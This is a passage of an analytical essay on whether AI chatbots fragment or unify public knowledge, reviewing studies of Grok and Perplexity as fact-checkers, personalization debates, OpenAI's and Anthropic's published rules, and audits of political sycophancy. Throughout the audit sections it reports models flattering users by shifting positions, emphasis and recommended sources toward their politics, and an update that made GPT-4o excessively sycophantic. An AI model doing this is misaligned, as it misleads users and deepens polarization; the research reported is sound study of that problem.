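The best evidence from everyday use comes from X, where anyone who doubts a post can tag the chatbots Grok or Perplexity and get a public answer underneath. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1.67 million such requests in English from February to September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most were about politics, economics and current events.

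People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans than posts by Democrats, so Republicans were often checking their own side. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters did in earlier research. Smith takes Grok's ratings as a sign that developers have trouble giving a model their own politics, since Musk has tried hard to make Grok less "woke".

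When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false, and the remaining third fell in between. This is less agreement than the phrase "much alike" suggests.

*@Grok Is This True?* found that, on a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity did so 57.7% of the time. The human checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so even an excellent bot could not have scored close to 100%. Versions of Grok accessed through its developer interface did about as well as the humans. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites different figures from the same project, apparently from a later version. On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3%.

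Wack and Warren's own study covers January and February 2026 and finds closer agreement between the bots. They gave Perplexity a sample of posts that Grok had already judged. Among the claims Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. The newer models may be more alike, but part of the closer agreement probably comes from the method, since these percentages exclude posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% true. It therefore confirmed posts about as often as it corrected them, which human fact-checkers seldom do.

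Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence, so readers who doubted those answers had no source to check.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and his coauthors found that fact-checks by the bots improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. But Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to verdicts they knew came from Grok, though not to those they knew came from Perplexity. When the parties react differently, the same answer can push them further apart. Suppose one party puts the chance that a claim is true at 80%, the other puts it at 50%, and a chatbot answers 95%. If only the first party listens and moves a third of the way toward that answer, it ends up at 85%, and the gap grows from 30 points to 35.

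The reach of these answers is also limited. *Asking Grok* (2026), Bobek and colleagues' study of 169,137 exchanges, found that most users had prompted Grok only once, and Wack and Warren note that its replies often reach small audiences. Grok may also be displacing X's Community Notes, a system built to find agreement, in which volunteers write corrections and other users rate them. Indicator, a publication on online deception, reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that the numbers of notes, contributors and ratings fell below the expected trend in the three months after Grok's launch.

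Chatbots are particularly weak on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documented Grok's difficulties while fake and recycled footage was flooding the platform, and Indicator advises against trusting Grok for a single verdict on fast-moving stories or images of conflict. The text that models have in common was written before the event, so it can't show what happened an hour ago.

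Evidence from X is also only indirect evidence about private advice, because other users can see Grok's answer and argue with it. A person whom Grok corrects in public lacks the privacy that Levitz says makes it easier to back down.

### Whether the similarity will last

Today's chatbots are trained on overlapping data, but future ones may not be, and companies may start using that data differently. Matthews acknowledges this by describing models "at least as they exist now". Readers of Smith's essay on his site, Noahpinion, objected that developers would soon train models to argue like lawyers, picking whichever facts suited their side. Levitz worries more that a company that failed to win corporate customers might try to hold consumers' attention instead, and find that flattery works better than accuracy.

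The advocates reply that biasing a chatbot is expensive, and their main example is Grok. In 2025 xAI, Musk's company, updated Grok to make politically incorrect claims and to assume that the media were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had to reverse many of the changes. The Argument adds that Grok 4 still scored slightly further left than Claude in one analysis. It concedes that a sustained effort costing a few hundred million dollars might produce a useful right-wing model. Kokotajlo's prediction of separate political systems has also failed so far, which supports the advocates.

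The Grok episode is good evidence that crude instructions can ruin a product, but weaker evidence about small changes. The New York Times found that Grok had moved right on government and the economy while its answers on social questions still leaned left, so xAI apparently managed to shift some of its answers without making it unusable. The conspiracy experiments are also a problem for the advocates, because a short instruction was enough to make a standard model argue persuasively for one side. A political campaign could use such a chatbot even if it did poorly on unrelated tasks, such as answering questions about case law.

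Matthews regards sycophancy as the strongest reason to doubt his theory. He suspects that it produces serious delusions in only a minority of users, after very long conversations, and that companies will reduce it to avoid paying damages. He admits he doesn't know this. His argument applies best when someone asks a short factual question with little context, which he thinks is how most people use these systems. It applies less well to an assistant that keeps a user profile.

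The Argument accounts differently for people who use the same models to reach opposite conclusions, comparing them to readers of printed books, who also disagreed with one another although a limited number of institutions controlled what was printed. On this view, differences in output don't matter much as long as there are only a few producers. That is a reasonable definition of a centralized technology, but it doesn't settle whether public knowledge will fragment. If two neighbors get different accident figures for the same road from one company, the shared source doesn't bring them closer to agreement.

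## The case for advisors that differ from user to user

Writers who fear fragmentation and writers who expect convergence agree that people are better off with common answers. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who try to build AI systems that can serve people with conflicting values, worry more about a few models giving everyone the same advice. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three designs. An "Overton" model sets out the range of reasonable answers to a question, a "steerable" model answers from whichever viewpoint the user requests, and a "distributional" model gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population would.

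These designs pose different risks of fragmentation. If a Catholic and a secular liberal both ask whether euthanasia should be legal, an Overton model gives them the same survey of opinion, which might satisfy someone worried about fragmentation. Only the steerable model would deliberately give them different answers. So a developer can reject a single official viewpoint without personalizing answers.

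### Respect for users' values

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, make the fullest case for fitting a model to each user. They argue that people legitimately differ in their values and in how they like to be spoken to, so no single round of preference training can represent them all. A model that learns from each user's feedback would shift some control from the company to that user.

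OpenAI gives a related reason for letting users and developers direct its models. In *our approach to the model spec*, it says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Kirk and colleagues admit that autonomy is an odd benefit to claim for personalization, since critics usually accuse recommender systems of reducing it. The autonomy argument is much stronger for preferences that users state than for profiles that the assistant compiles. A system that knows little about someone may infer her preferences from those of similar people. In one project that Kirk and colleagues cite, a language model inferred people's values from single remarks. It treated "I miss my mum" as a sign of benevolence, and a parent's remark about making a daughter sleep in her own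 bed as a sign that the speaker valued power and conformity.

### People whom an average model fits badly

Preference training can leave a minority poorly served even when its raters are representative. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a brisk answer to a gentle one. The usual reward model treats the probability that a rater picks the brisk answer as 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the brisk answer's lead in reward. An 80% preference gives d = ln 4, or about 1.4. An assistant trained only to maximize reward will give the brisk answer every time, including to the 20% who prefer the gentle one. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the assistant would still need to know something about who is asking to give each group the answer it prefers.

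The raters aren't representative either. Kirk and colleagues complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", citing an OpenAI project in which five contractors supplied half the data and an Anthropic project in which roughly 20 workers supplied 80%. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers with American opinion polls and found that the models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65 and the widowed.

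People who might gain from personalized advisors include speakers of dialects that models handle badly, people with disabilities, and anyone whose customs differ from the default. Kirk and colleagues mention an early OpenAI system that described a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) hope for tutors that adapt to what each student knows and needs. They also want lessons matched to "auditory" or "visual" learners, but controlled studies have mostly failed to find that such matching helps. Almost none of these benefits require the assistant to give people different facts, since it can, for example, make an explanation of photosynthesis easier without changing the facts in it.

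### One slant for everyone

Another argument for variety is that a mistake in a dominant advisor reaches everyone at once, and nobody has a different answer to compare it with. This supports having several independently built advisors more than having one that adapts to each user. A single model that has the wrong dose for a drug can mislead a million patients even if it adjusts its tone for each of them.

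Some critics think mainstream chatbots already share a political bias. Racket News' *Humans, Unite* accuses them of enforcing an orthodoxy by policing what people see and producing huge quantities of "correct" text. The article responds to a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots answered political questions designed by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. Sean Westwood, the Dartmouth researcher, told the Post that on average the chatbots did not represent policy debates neutrally. The writer Matthew Yglesias replied that the most advanced technology in the world has progressive views and conservatives' only reaction is to get mad. Racket News took him to mean that the chatbots had weighed the policies and found the progressive ones better.

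Testing a model's answers can show that it has a political lean, but not why. Racket News blames a decade of work by center-left politicians, campaign groups and regulators. The lean could also have arisen without a plan. Kirk and colleagues cite earlier research in which additional preference training moved a model toward liberal positions and made its answers on gun rights and immigration more polarized. Whatever the cause, the lean affects a conservative user in much the same way and is a fair reason to want an alternative.

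There is also evidence that the models are less uniform than these critics suppose. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog ran more than 300,000 generated scenarios through several companies' models and found meaningful differences between at least two models in over 220,000. In more than 70,000, some models favored a value that others opposed. These counts overstate everyday disagreement, because a scenario counted if any two models differed. Much of the disagreement also seems accidental. Where models disagreed most, they broke their developers' written rules 5 to 13 times as often, which the researchers attribute to gaps and contradictions in the rules. Someone who wants a real choice of outlooks would get little from that kind of variety.

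### Evidence that models make people more alike

The best experiments on whether AI makes people's work more alike concern writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, while others could get either one idea or up to five from GPT-4. A separate group of 600 readers judged the AI-assisted stories to be more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But the assisted stories also resembled one another more, so a tool that each writer had a reason to use made the collection as a whole less varied.

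Preference training may be partly responsible for language models making people's writing more alike. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. Essays became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the similarity came from the text the model contributed.

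The common style is also closer to how some people already write than to how others do. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks with or without AI suggestions. They reported that the suggestions moved Indian participants toward American ways of writing (*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*). Switching to a different model may not help much. Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers were versions of two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025).

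AI assistants can also shift people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Participants given an assistant set up to favor one side wrote more in favor of that side, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. An assistant with one slant and a billion users could presumably shift many of their opinions in the same direction, although the researchers chose the slant in this study and made it stronger than a commercial product's is likely to be.

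All these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and none measured whether people ended up believing the same facts. Two people can write in the same bland style but cite different murder counts, so similar prose is poor evidence against fragmentation, and a society could have both problems.

Personalization might not eliminate the sameness either. Kirk and colleagues distinguish between users who grow more like the technology's defaults, users who grow more like similar users, and users who grow more like their own past selves. Fitting a model to each person weakens the first effect but could strengthen the other two, because the model keeps returning to what the user, or people like her, approved of before.

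### Personalization within bounds

For this reason Kirk and colleagues don't recommend unlimited personalization. They pair many of its benefits with risks. For example, people can more easily become dependent on a more useful assistant, or mistake a more empathetic one for a person. They list polarization into echo chambers among the risks to society, and warn that personalized language models could combine the faults of language models with those of social media feeds. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) similarly warns that tailored delivery could "fragment public discourse" by exposing people selectively to information.

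Their proposal has three tiers. National or international rules set limits that nobody can switch off. Each company may add its own restrictions and requirements within those limits, and users can then adjust the model to their preferences within the bounds set by both. For example, a state might prohibit help with fraud, a company might bar its model from producing slurs, and a user might ask for short answers from a Buddhist point of view.

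The framework does more to settle who may set a limit than where the limit should be. Someone still has to decide which tier facts belong to. If they belong to the user's tier, a user can have the chatbot give him whatever version of the murder count he prefers. If they belong to the state's tier, the government decides what chatbots may treat as true, which few people who value pluralism would want. The remaining option is to let the companies decide, but the critics of chatbot orthodoxy already distrust their judgment.

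### Vary the advice, hold the facts

Many people who want both variety and a shared baseline settle on a compromise in which the assistant adapts its style and advice to the user's values but gives everyone the same facts. This works well in easy cases, such as giving a vegan and a beef eater different recipes but the same information about vitamin B12.

It is harder to apply when the assistant selects among true facts. Suppose ten independent findings bear on whether a policing policy reduced crime. Six support it, and each doubles the odds that the policy worked. Four count against it, and each halves them. A reader who starts at even odds and sees all ten should end at 4 to 1, or 80%. A reader who sees only the six favorable findings ends at 64 to 1, above 98%, and one who sees only the other four ends at 1 to 16, about 6%. The assistant has told neither of them anything false, and they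 now disagree about a fact. (The calculation assumes that they don't suspect the selection. A reader who did would move less.)

So the rule has to cover the overall impression as well as the individual sentences. One test is to imagine two users swapping answers. If reading the other's answer would change what either user believes about the question they both asked, the assistant varied the facts. The woman who parks on the street can hear about car thefts first, as long as she also hears that murders fell. The test is rough because order and emphasis also influence people, and no answer has room for everything.

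A Muslim mother in Britain might ask an AI advisor whether her son should have the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. British clinics have used two brands, and only one contains pork gelatine. A good answer would mention this and suggest that she ask for the gelatine-free brand. A secular parent has no use for this information. Both parents should learn that two doses are about 97% effective against measles, that the vaccine does not cause autism, and that measles can kill. Tailoring the answer is appropriate here because the extra fact helps the mother act on her values without changing what she believes about the disease.

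When a Muslim mother asks an AI assistant about a measles vaccine that contains gelatine, the line between facts and values can blur. If the answer spends five paragraphs on gelatine and one clause on measles, she could reasonably conclude that the religious question is the main one. Some Muslim scholars accept gelatine in medicine because they hold that processing has transformed it, and others do not. Even if the assistant reports these views accurately, it influences her decision by choosing whom to quote. Whether the vaccine is "safe" is also partly a value judgment. It causes a fever-related seizure in roughly one child in several thousand. The assistant should give every parent the same number, but parents can differ about how much that risk matters. And if the mother never mentioned her religion, the assistant would be guessing it, perhaps from her name.

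The compromise also does little about errors that all users share. In early 2020 the World Health Organization and American health officials advised healthy people against wearing masks, then reversed that advice within months. An assistant that took its facts from official guidance would have repeated the original advice to everyone. It would do better to keep the evidence and the degree of uncertainty the same for every user, and let its verdict follow from them. Marchal and colleagues ask for something close to this when they make trust in an AI system conditional on falsifiability and on technical records of where its information came from.

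### How OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's published rules, stated the compromise almost outright. It said that on objective questions, the factual parts of an answer should not change with the way a user phrases the question. It also counted selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as ways of steering a user, and it treated deliberately withholding information as a form of lying if that information would materially change someone's understanding.

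But users and developers could override these defaults to get a preferred viewpoint. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and a user who asks for its opinion gets a flat "No". OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. Respect for the user's autonomy can hardly justify that answer, since the developer chose the slant. The company was stricter about ChatGPT itself, where it did not allow third parties to introduce biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

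OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the revision of October 29, 2026. The model should still approach questions objectively by default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Under this rule, the model could give the Muslim mother the religious case against vaccination if she asked for it, but should not do so merely because her profile mentions a mosque.

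Under the same revision, the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), it should not overgeneralize from a user's history, and should work what it knows into the answer silently or naturally where possible. Doing this silently makes conversation smoother but hides the tailoring from the user. A user who doesn't know that her profile influenced an answer can't object to the tailoring and has no reason to ask what someone else would have been told.

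Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses similar questions. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and keep its own opinions to itself, though businesses that build on Claude can change this, for instance to offer debate practice. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly even if some people won't welcome it. Claude may let compassion guide what it emphasizes, but it may not create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. That distinction depends on whether Claude means to mislead, which an outsider comparing two answers can't easily determine.

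A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though the company's own rules prohibited sycophancy. When OpenAI released the 2026 Spec, it conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

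## Whether assistants tell different users different things

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to distort facts to suit the user. To audit whether the models comply, researchers ask an assistant the same question many times, change only the clues about the user's politics, and compare the answers. Fortune (2025) reported that MIT researchers collected 16 million answers to election questions in 2024 and concluded that models "can be sensitive to steering". Some later audits stage whole conversations, because people are more likely to reveal their politics by complaining about something than by naming their party.

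### Personas that argue with the chatbot

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) audited ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Grok early in 2026. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played users with five political personas, from a far-right populist to an anti-establishment progressive, in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The researchers ran each of the 15 combinations of persona and tone 100 times, on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The personas argued from their beliefs but never named their ideology.

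The researchers measured agreement in two ways. The persona ended each conversation with a codeword that recorded whether the chatbot had come to agree with it. Software also turned every message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how close the chatbot's messages were to the persona's. The team also compared the news sources that the chatbots recommended and asked six factual questions after the conversations. Three of these asked for a confidence level from 0 to 100 in a claim, such as that the 2020 election was secure.

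In the best-known result from *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. By the codeword measure, agreement ranged from 50% to 98% depending on the persona and tone.

These figures partly measure how a chatbot behaves under pressure, because the researchers instructed every persona to convince the chatbot and to stop once the persona had succeeded or decided it never would. Most people who ask about vaccines are not trying to win an argument. DeepSeek also judged its own success, so it might have counted a chatbot that politely conceded a point or two as persuaded.

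Many of the personas' positions were also easy to accept. The far-right persona believed that individuals have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal persona believed that medical professionals and regulators should determine vaccine safety. A chatbot could agree with both without saying anything false.

Bisbee and his coauthors checked whether the personas had given way instead. In GPT-4o's ratings of the transcripts, the persona held its position in more than 85% of conversations for most combinations. They still describe their estimates as an upper bound, because DeepSeek expresses political views more clearly and consistently than most people do.

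### Settled facts

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used scripted users who revealed their opinions but did not try to persuade the chatbot. Each user greeted the chatbot, explained why the topic was on their mind, gave their view over several messages and thanked it. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer, without indicating which answer they wanted. The scripts were identical apart from the user's views, which Timoneda assigned at random. Other conversations opened with the question, to test how the chatbot answered without information about the user.

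The experiment covered five topics: abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. It included 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and user, or 7,500 in all. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-5.5 and Claude also scored the answers from 0 to 10. They agreed in 93.9% of cases, and the results held when Timoneda used either model's scores alone.

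On climate change, a score of 10 represented the view that warming is serious and caused by humans. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged above 9.8 both for strong skeptics and for people who strongly accepted the science. Gemma's answers also followed the science, but it took a position in only a little over half of its answers to skeptics, compared with nearly all of its answers to everyone else. Skeptics who used Gemma were therefore less likely to see the consensus stated plainly.

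Grok did adjust its answers, averaging 9.64 when given no information about the user and 6.78 for strong skeptics. Most of its answers to skeptics said that humans cause warming but played down how serious it is, and between a fifth and a third fully agreed with the skeptic. On Nazism, all six systems condemned the regime whether the user was sympathetic to it or neutral.

Bisbee and colleagues also found that answers on settled science changed little. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, both chatbots said "no" in over 90% of their answers overall, and ChatGPT did so almost every time. Politics also made little difference to what the chatbots gave as the main cause of global warming.

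The exception was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" in about 60–70% of its answers to the far-right persona and over 85% of those to centrists and liberals. Grok's rate varied less, from about 65% to 75%. Answers without an explicit "no" usually acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence. So two users could receive the same fact but come away with different impressions of how certain it was.

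ChatGPT's numerical ratings also varied by persona. Its confidence that the 2020 election was secure differed even between the far-right and mainstream conservative personas, whose opening statements GPT-4o had trouble telling apart.

On settled facts, most systems give people with different politics the same answer. The clearest exception is Grok on climate change. But these audits used famous controversies, which developers have good reason to prepare for. OpenAI has probably not checked whether ChatGPT gives gun owners and prison reformers the same figure for the number of murders in their city.

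### Contested questions

Timoneda calls the pattern of a system's political answers its "speech regime". The pattern includes whether the system takes a position, which position it takes, and how both depend on the topic and the user. It can result from training as well as from a developer's rules, so the term does not imply that anyone designed it.

Assistants fall into five types. An *engager* answers most users and adapts its position to them, while a *fixed-position* system gives them all the same answer. An *abstainer* takes a position with almost no one. A *selective abstainer* answers some kinds of user much more often than others. A *conditional engager* usually declines, but when it answers, its position follows the user's.

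The table shows Timoneda's average scores on abortion for different kinds of user, on a scale from 0 (should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (should be legal in all cases). The averages include only answers that took a position.

| System | Answers taking no position | Lowest and highest average score | Speech regime |
|---|---:|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | Engager |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | Conditional engager |
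| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | Conditional engager |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | Conditional engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate | Selective abstainer |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None | Abstainer |

GPT's answers to strongly liberal users supported legal abortion in nearly all cases, while its answers to strongly conservative users proposed a compromise. DeepSeek rarely answered, but its answers differed more between users. Those to strong conservatives supported an almost total ban, and those to everyone else were liberal. Mistral's answers were liberal for all users, and Grok's were conservative on average.

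Claude treated users differently mainly in how often it took a position. It did so in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of those to everyone else. Those positions weren't always conservative, and there were only 65 in total, so they are weak evidence that Claude agrees with whoever is asking.

Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it lays out both sides without choosing one. Gemma refused all 900 times by this definition, but its first replies described the arguments on each side at length. Someone who wants a balanced survey of opinion would call that a good answer. Laying out both sides is also close to Anthropic's stated default for Claude, so the 35% for strong conservatives is a departure from that default.

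A system can express different opinions to different users and still decline to take a side when asked directly. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the replies that systems gave while users were still explaining their views. In the last of these replies, DeepSeek averaged 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals, while Mistral averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Many of these users then asked whether abortion should be legal and were told that the system took no side.

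All six systems moved toward the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, including Gemma, which never took a side on abortion. This shows that a system that holds back on politics can still adapt to its user. Timoneda infers that developers leave this tendency alone where nothing is at stake and suppress it on sensitive subjects.

The assistants' restraint also varies by contested subject. On Catalan independence, Claude declined to answer nearly all users, whatever their views, while DeepSeek answered most users and agreed with them. In the abortion conversations, Timoneda also asked about gun control, which the users hadn't mentioned. Only Grok's answers on guns followed the user's stated views on abortion.

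An average score can hide whether an assistant gives different groups different answers, or answers at all. Suppose one assistant gives liberals answers that score 8 and conservatives answers that score 2, another gives everyone answers that score 5, and a third declines every question and an auditor scores each refusal as 5. All three average 5 if equal numbers of liberals and conservatives use them.

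Timoneda found a real example in two releases of Grok. In February 2026, Grok 3 rarely took a position on abortion until the user had pressed it twice. When it did, its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 had stopped agreeing with strong liberals, for whom its answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, but its answers to strong conservatives still averaged 0.83. With refusals scored as 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72. The change matches Musk's stated aims for Grok, but an outside audit can't establish whether xAI intended it.

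Assistants' answers to contested questions vary with the user's politics, and how much they vary depends heavily on the product. But whether abortion should be legal is largely a question of values, so if the answers change people's opinions, polarization is more likely than fragmentation.

### Stating a party outright

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) used a much simpler cue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They gave six models multiple-choice questions, either alone or after one sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The main test used the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. In total, they collected 30,990 responses.

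They then used the Wasserstein distance to measure whether each model's answers were closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans. This distance is the least total movement of probability along the answer options (amount times distance moved) needed to turn one set of answers into the other. With no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. The figure was 14–43% after the conservative sentence and 85–93% after a matching sentence from a progressive Democrat. Measured by distance, the conservative sentence shifted the answers about eight times as much as the progressive one.

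Part of this asymmetry arises because models that already give liberal answers have little room to move left. Törnberg and Schimmel also suspect that the models treat an anonymous questioner as someone who wants a liberal answer. When they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time with no introduction and 87% after the progressive introduction. Most of the models' descriptions of the anonymous questioner mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

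This complicates the complaint that chatbots have the same progressive slant for everybody. They do lean progressive when the user is anonymous, but a conservative who mentions her politics may never encounter that lean. The researchers don't claim that a perfectly neutral prompt would remove the lean. They accept that the models may have treated the conservative sentence partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative, but argue that this can't explain the whole pattern.

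Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models and found that all of them shifted toward a user's stated politics (La Banca, 2026, *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*). The tendency is evidently not limited to one company's training.

### Sources, vocabulary and emphasis

A chatbot can give different users the same facts but recommend different news sources. When Bisbee and his coauthors asked ChatGPT and Grok for news sources, both gave conservative personas more conservative outlets and liberal personas more liberal ones. Using AllSides' ratings of outlets' political lean, they found that 95% of Grok's recommendations of right-wing outlets went to the two conservative personas, and 81% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets went to the two liberal personas. ChatGPT recommended liberal and centrist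 sources more widely, while Grok did the same with conservative ones, especially Fox News.

Book recommendations also varied with the persona's politics. Grok made 98% of its recommendations of Naomi Klein, a left-wing critic of capitalism, to the progressive persona. In both systems, more than 60% of the recommendations of George Orwell, a democratic socialist, went to the far-right persona. Restaurant suggestions varied too, with ChatGPT recommending health-food places most often to progressives.

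Recommendations like these bear more directly on fragmentation than a chatbot's opinion of abortion does, because two people who follow them will read different accounts of the same events. These personas had not asked for sources that shared their politics, though a left-wing reader might well have asked for a left-wing newspaper anyway.

To find out whether similar adaptation happens outside the laboratory, the team analyzed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 English-language conversations between real people and older versions of ChatGPT. They compiled 60 pairs of terms that liberals and conservatives use for the same thing, such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant", and used them to score the user's and the assistant's language in each conversation from −1 (entirely liberal terms) to +1 (entirely conservative terms). They excluded conversations in which the user had asked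 for a particular political perspective.

In 7,674 political conversations, a one-point increase in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point increase in ChatGPT's. The estimate was nearly the same when comparing conversations about the same broad topic, and rose to 0.42 when comparing different conversations by the same person.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT picks up its users' vocabulary, but weaker evidence that it tells them different things. A reply to a question about "voter fraud" will naturally contain the phrase "voter fraud", even if it goes on to explain that fraud is rare. The check also can't confirm the 60–90% figure, because it didn't measure agreement.

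In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) studied how ChatGPT responds when it carries over a user's politics from earlier chats. They created a Republican and a Democratic persona, each with views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs, and a neutral persona with no stated views. They supplied these views through ChatGPT's memory or through its custom instructions, a settings page where users describe themselves. ChatGPT saved nothing to memory when they repeated the statements up to ten times, so they discussed the subjects with it until it stored a summary.

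They then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers differed in emphasis and vocabulary even when they covered the same material. Answers for the Republican persona focused more on the "economy" and "local" matters, while those for the Democratic persona focused more on "democracy" and "global" ones. Memory and custom instructions had similar effects. The researchers also compared the answers by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The most similar pair was the neutral persona and the Democratic persona with custom instructions.

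This test can't measure how large the effect is because it used only eight questions and one account for each remembered persona, and ChatGPT's wording varies by chance. It does show how an assistant might select different true statements for different users, for example by emphasizing local jobs in one answer about climate policy and global cooperation in another.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a stricter design, which changes what an AI agent remembers about a user's political party but keeps the question and the available search results the same. If the agent then cites a different mix of partisan sources, the search results can't be the reason.

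There is fairly strong evidence that assistants tailor their vocabulary and the sources they recommend to the user, but weaker evidence that they tailor which facts they include in an answer.

### Why the audits disagree

The audits give different impressions partly because they reveal the user's politics in different ways. Törnberg and Schimmel stated the user's party, Timoneda's users expressed opinions, and Bisbee's personas argued for their opinions. Models respond to these cues differently. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested identities and opinions separately on 13 models, and Timoneda takes its results to mean that the two shift answers through separate channels.

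Results also depend on the form of the answer. A model that must reply with a single letter can't explain both sides, so multiple-choice tests bring out positions that it might not state in conversation. Differing definitions of refusal also affect the results. Timoneda counted balanced answers as refusals, and by that measure most of the systems declined most questions about abortion, whereas the 13 models in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* never refused when the user stated only an opinion.

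Much of the remaining variation depends on the model and the question. Törnberg and Schimmel found a far larger shift for conservatives than for liberals, but on abortion GPT-5.5 shifted by similar amounts for both. Its average answer was 6.79 for an anonymous user, 1.6 points higher for strong liberals and 2.0 points lower for strong conservatives. A single figure for how much AI panders would combine results that depend on the product, the month and the subject.

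Most of these researchers also accessed models through developer interfaces or ran them on their own computers. Ordinary users use the company's app, which adds a system prompt and any information saved about them.

### Real users and their histories

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy has come closest to observing what ordinary users see. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a study of 160 American ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the midterm elections. Participants used their own accounts and asked the same questions about Senate candidates, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. Each participant asked every question twice with memory on and twice with it off, so the researchers could compare the effect of memory with the usual variation between repeated answers to the same question. Participants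 told the researchers their politics, but this was not passed on to ChatGPT.

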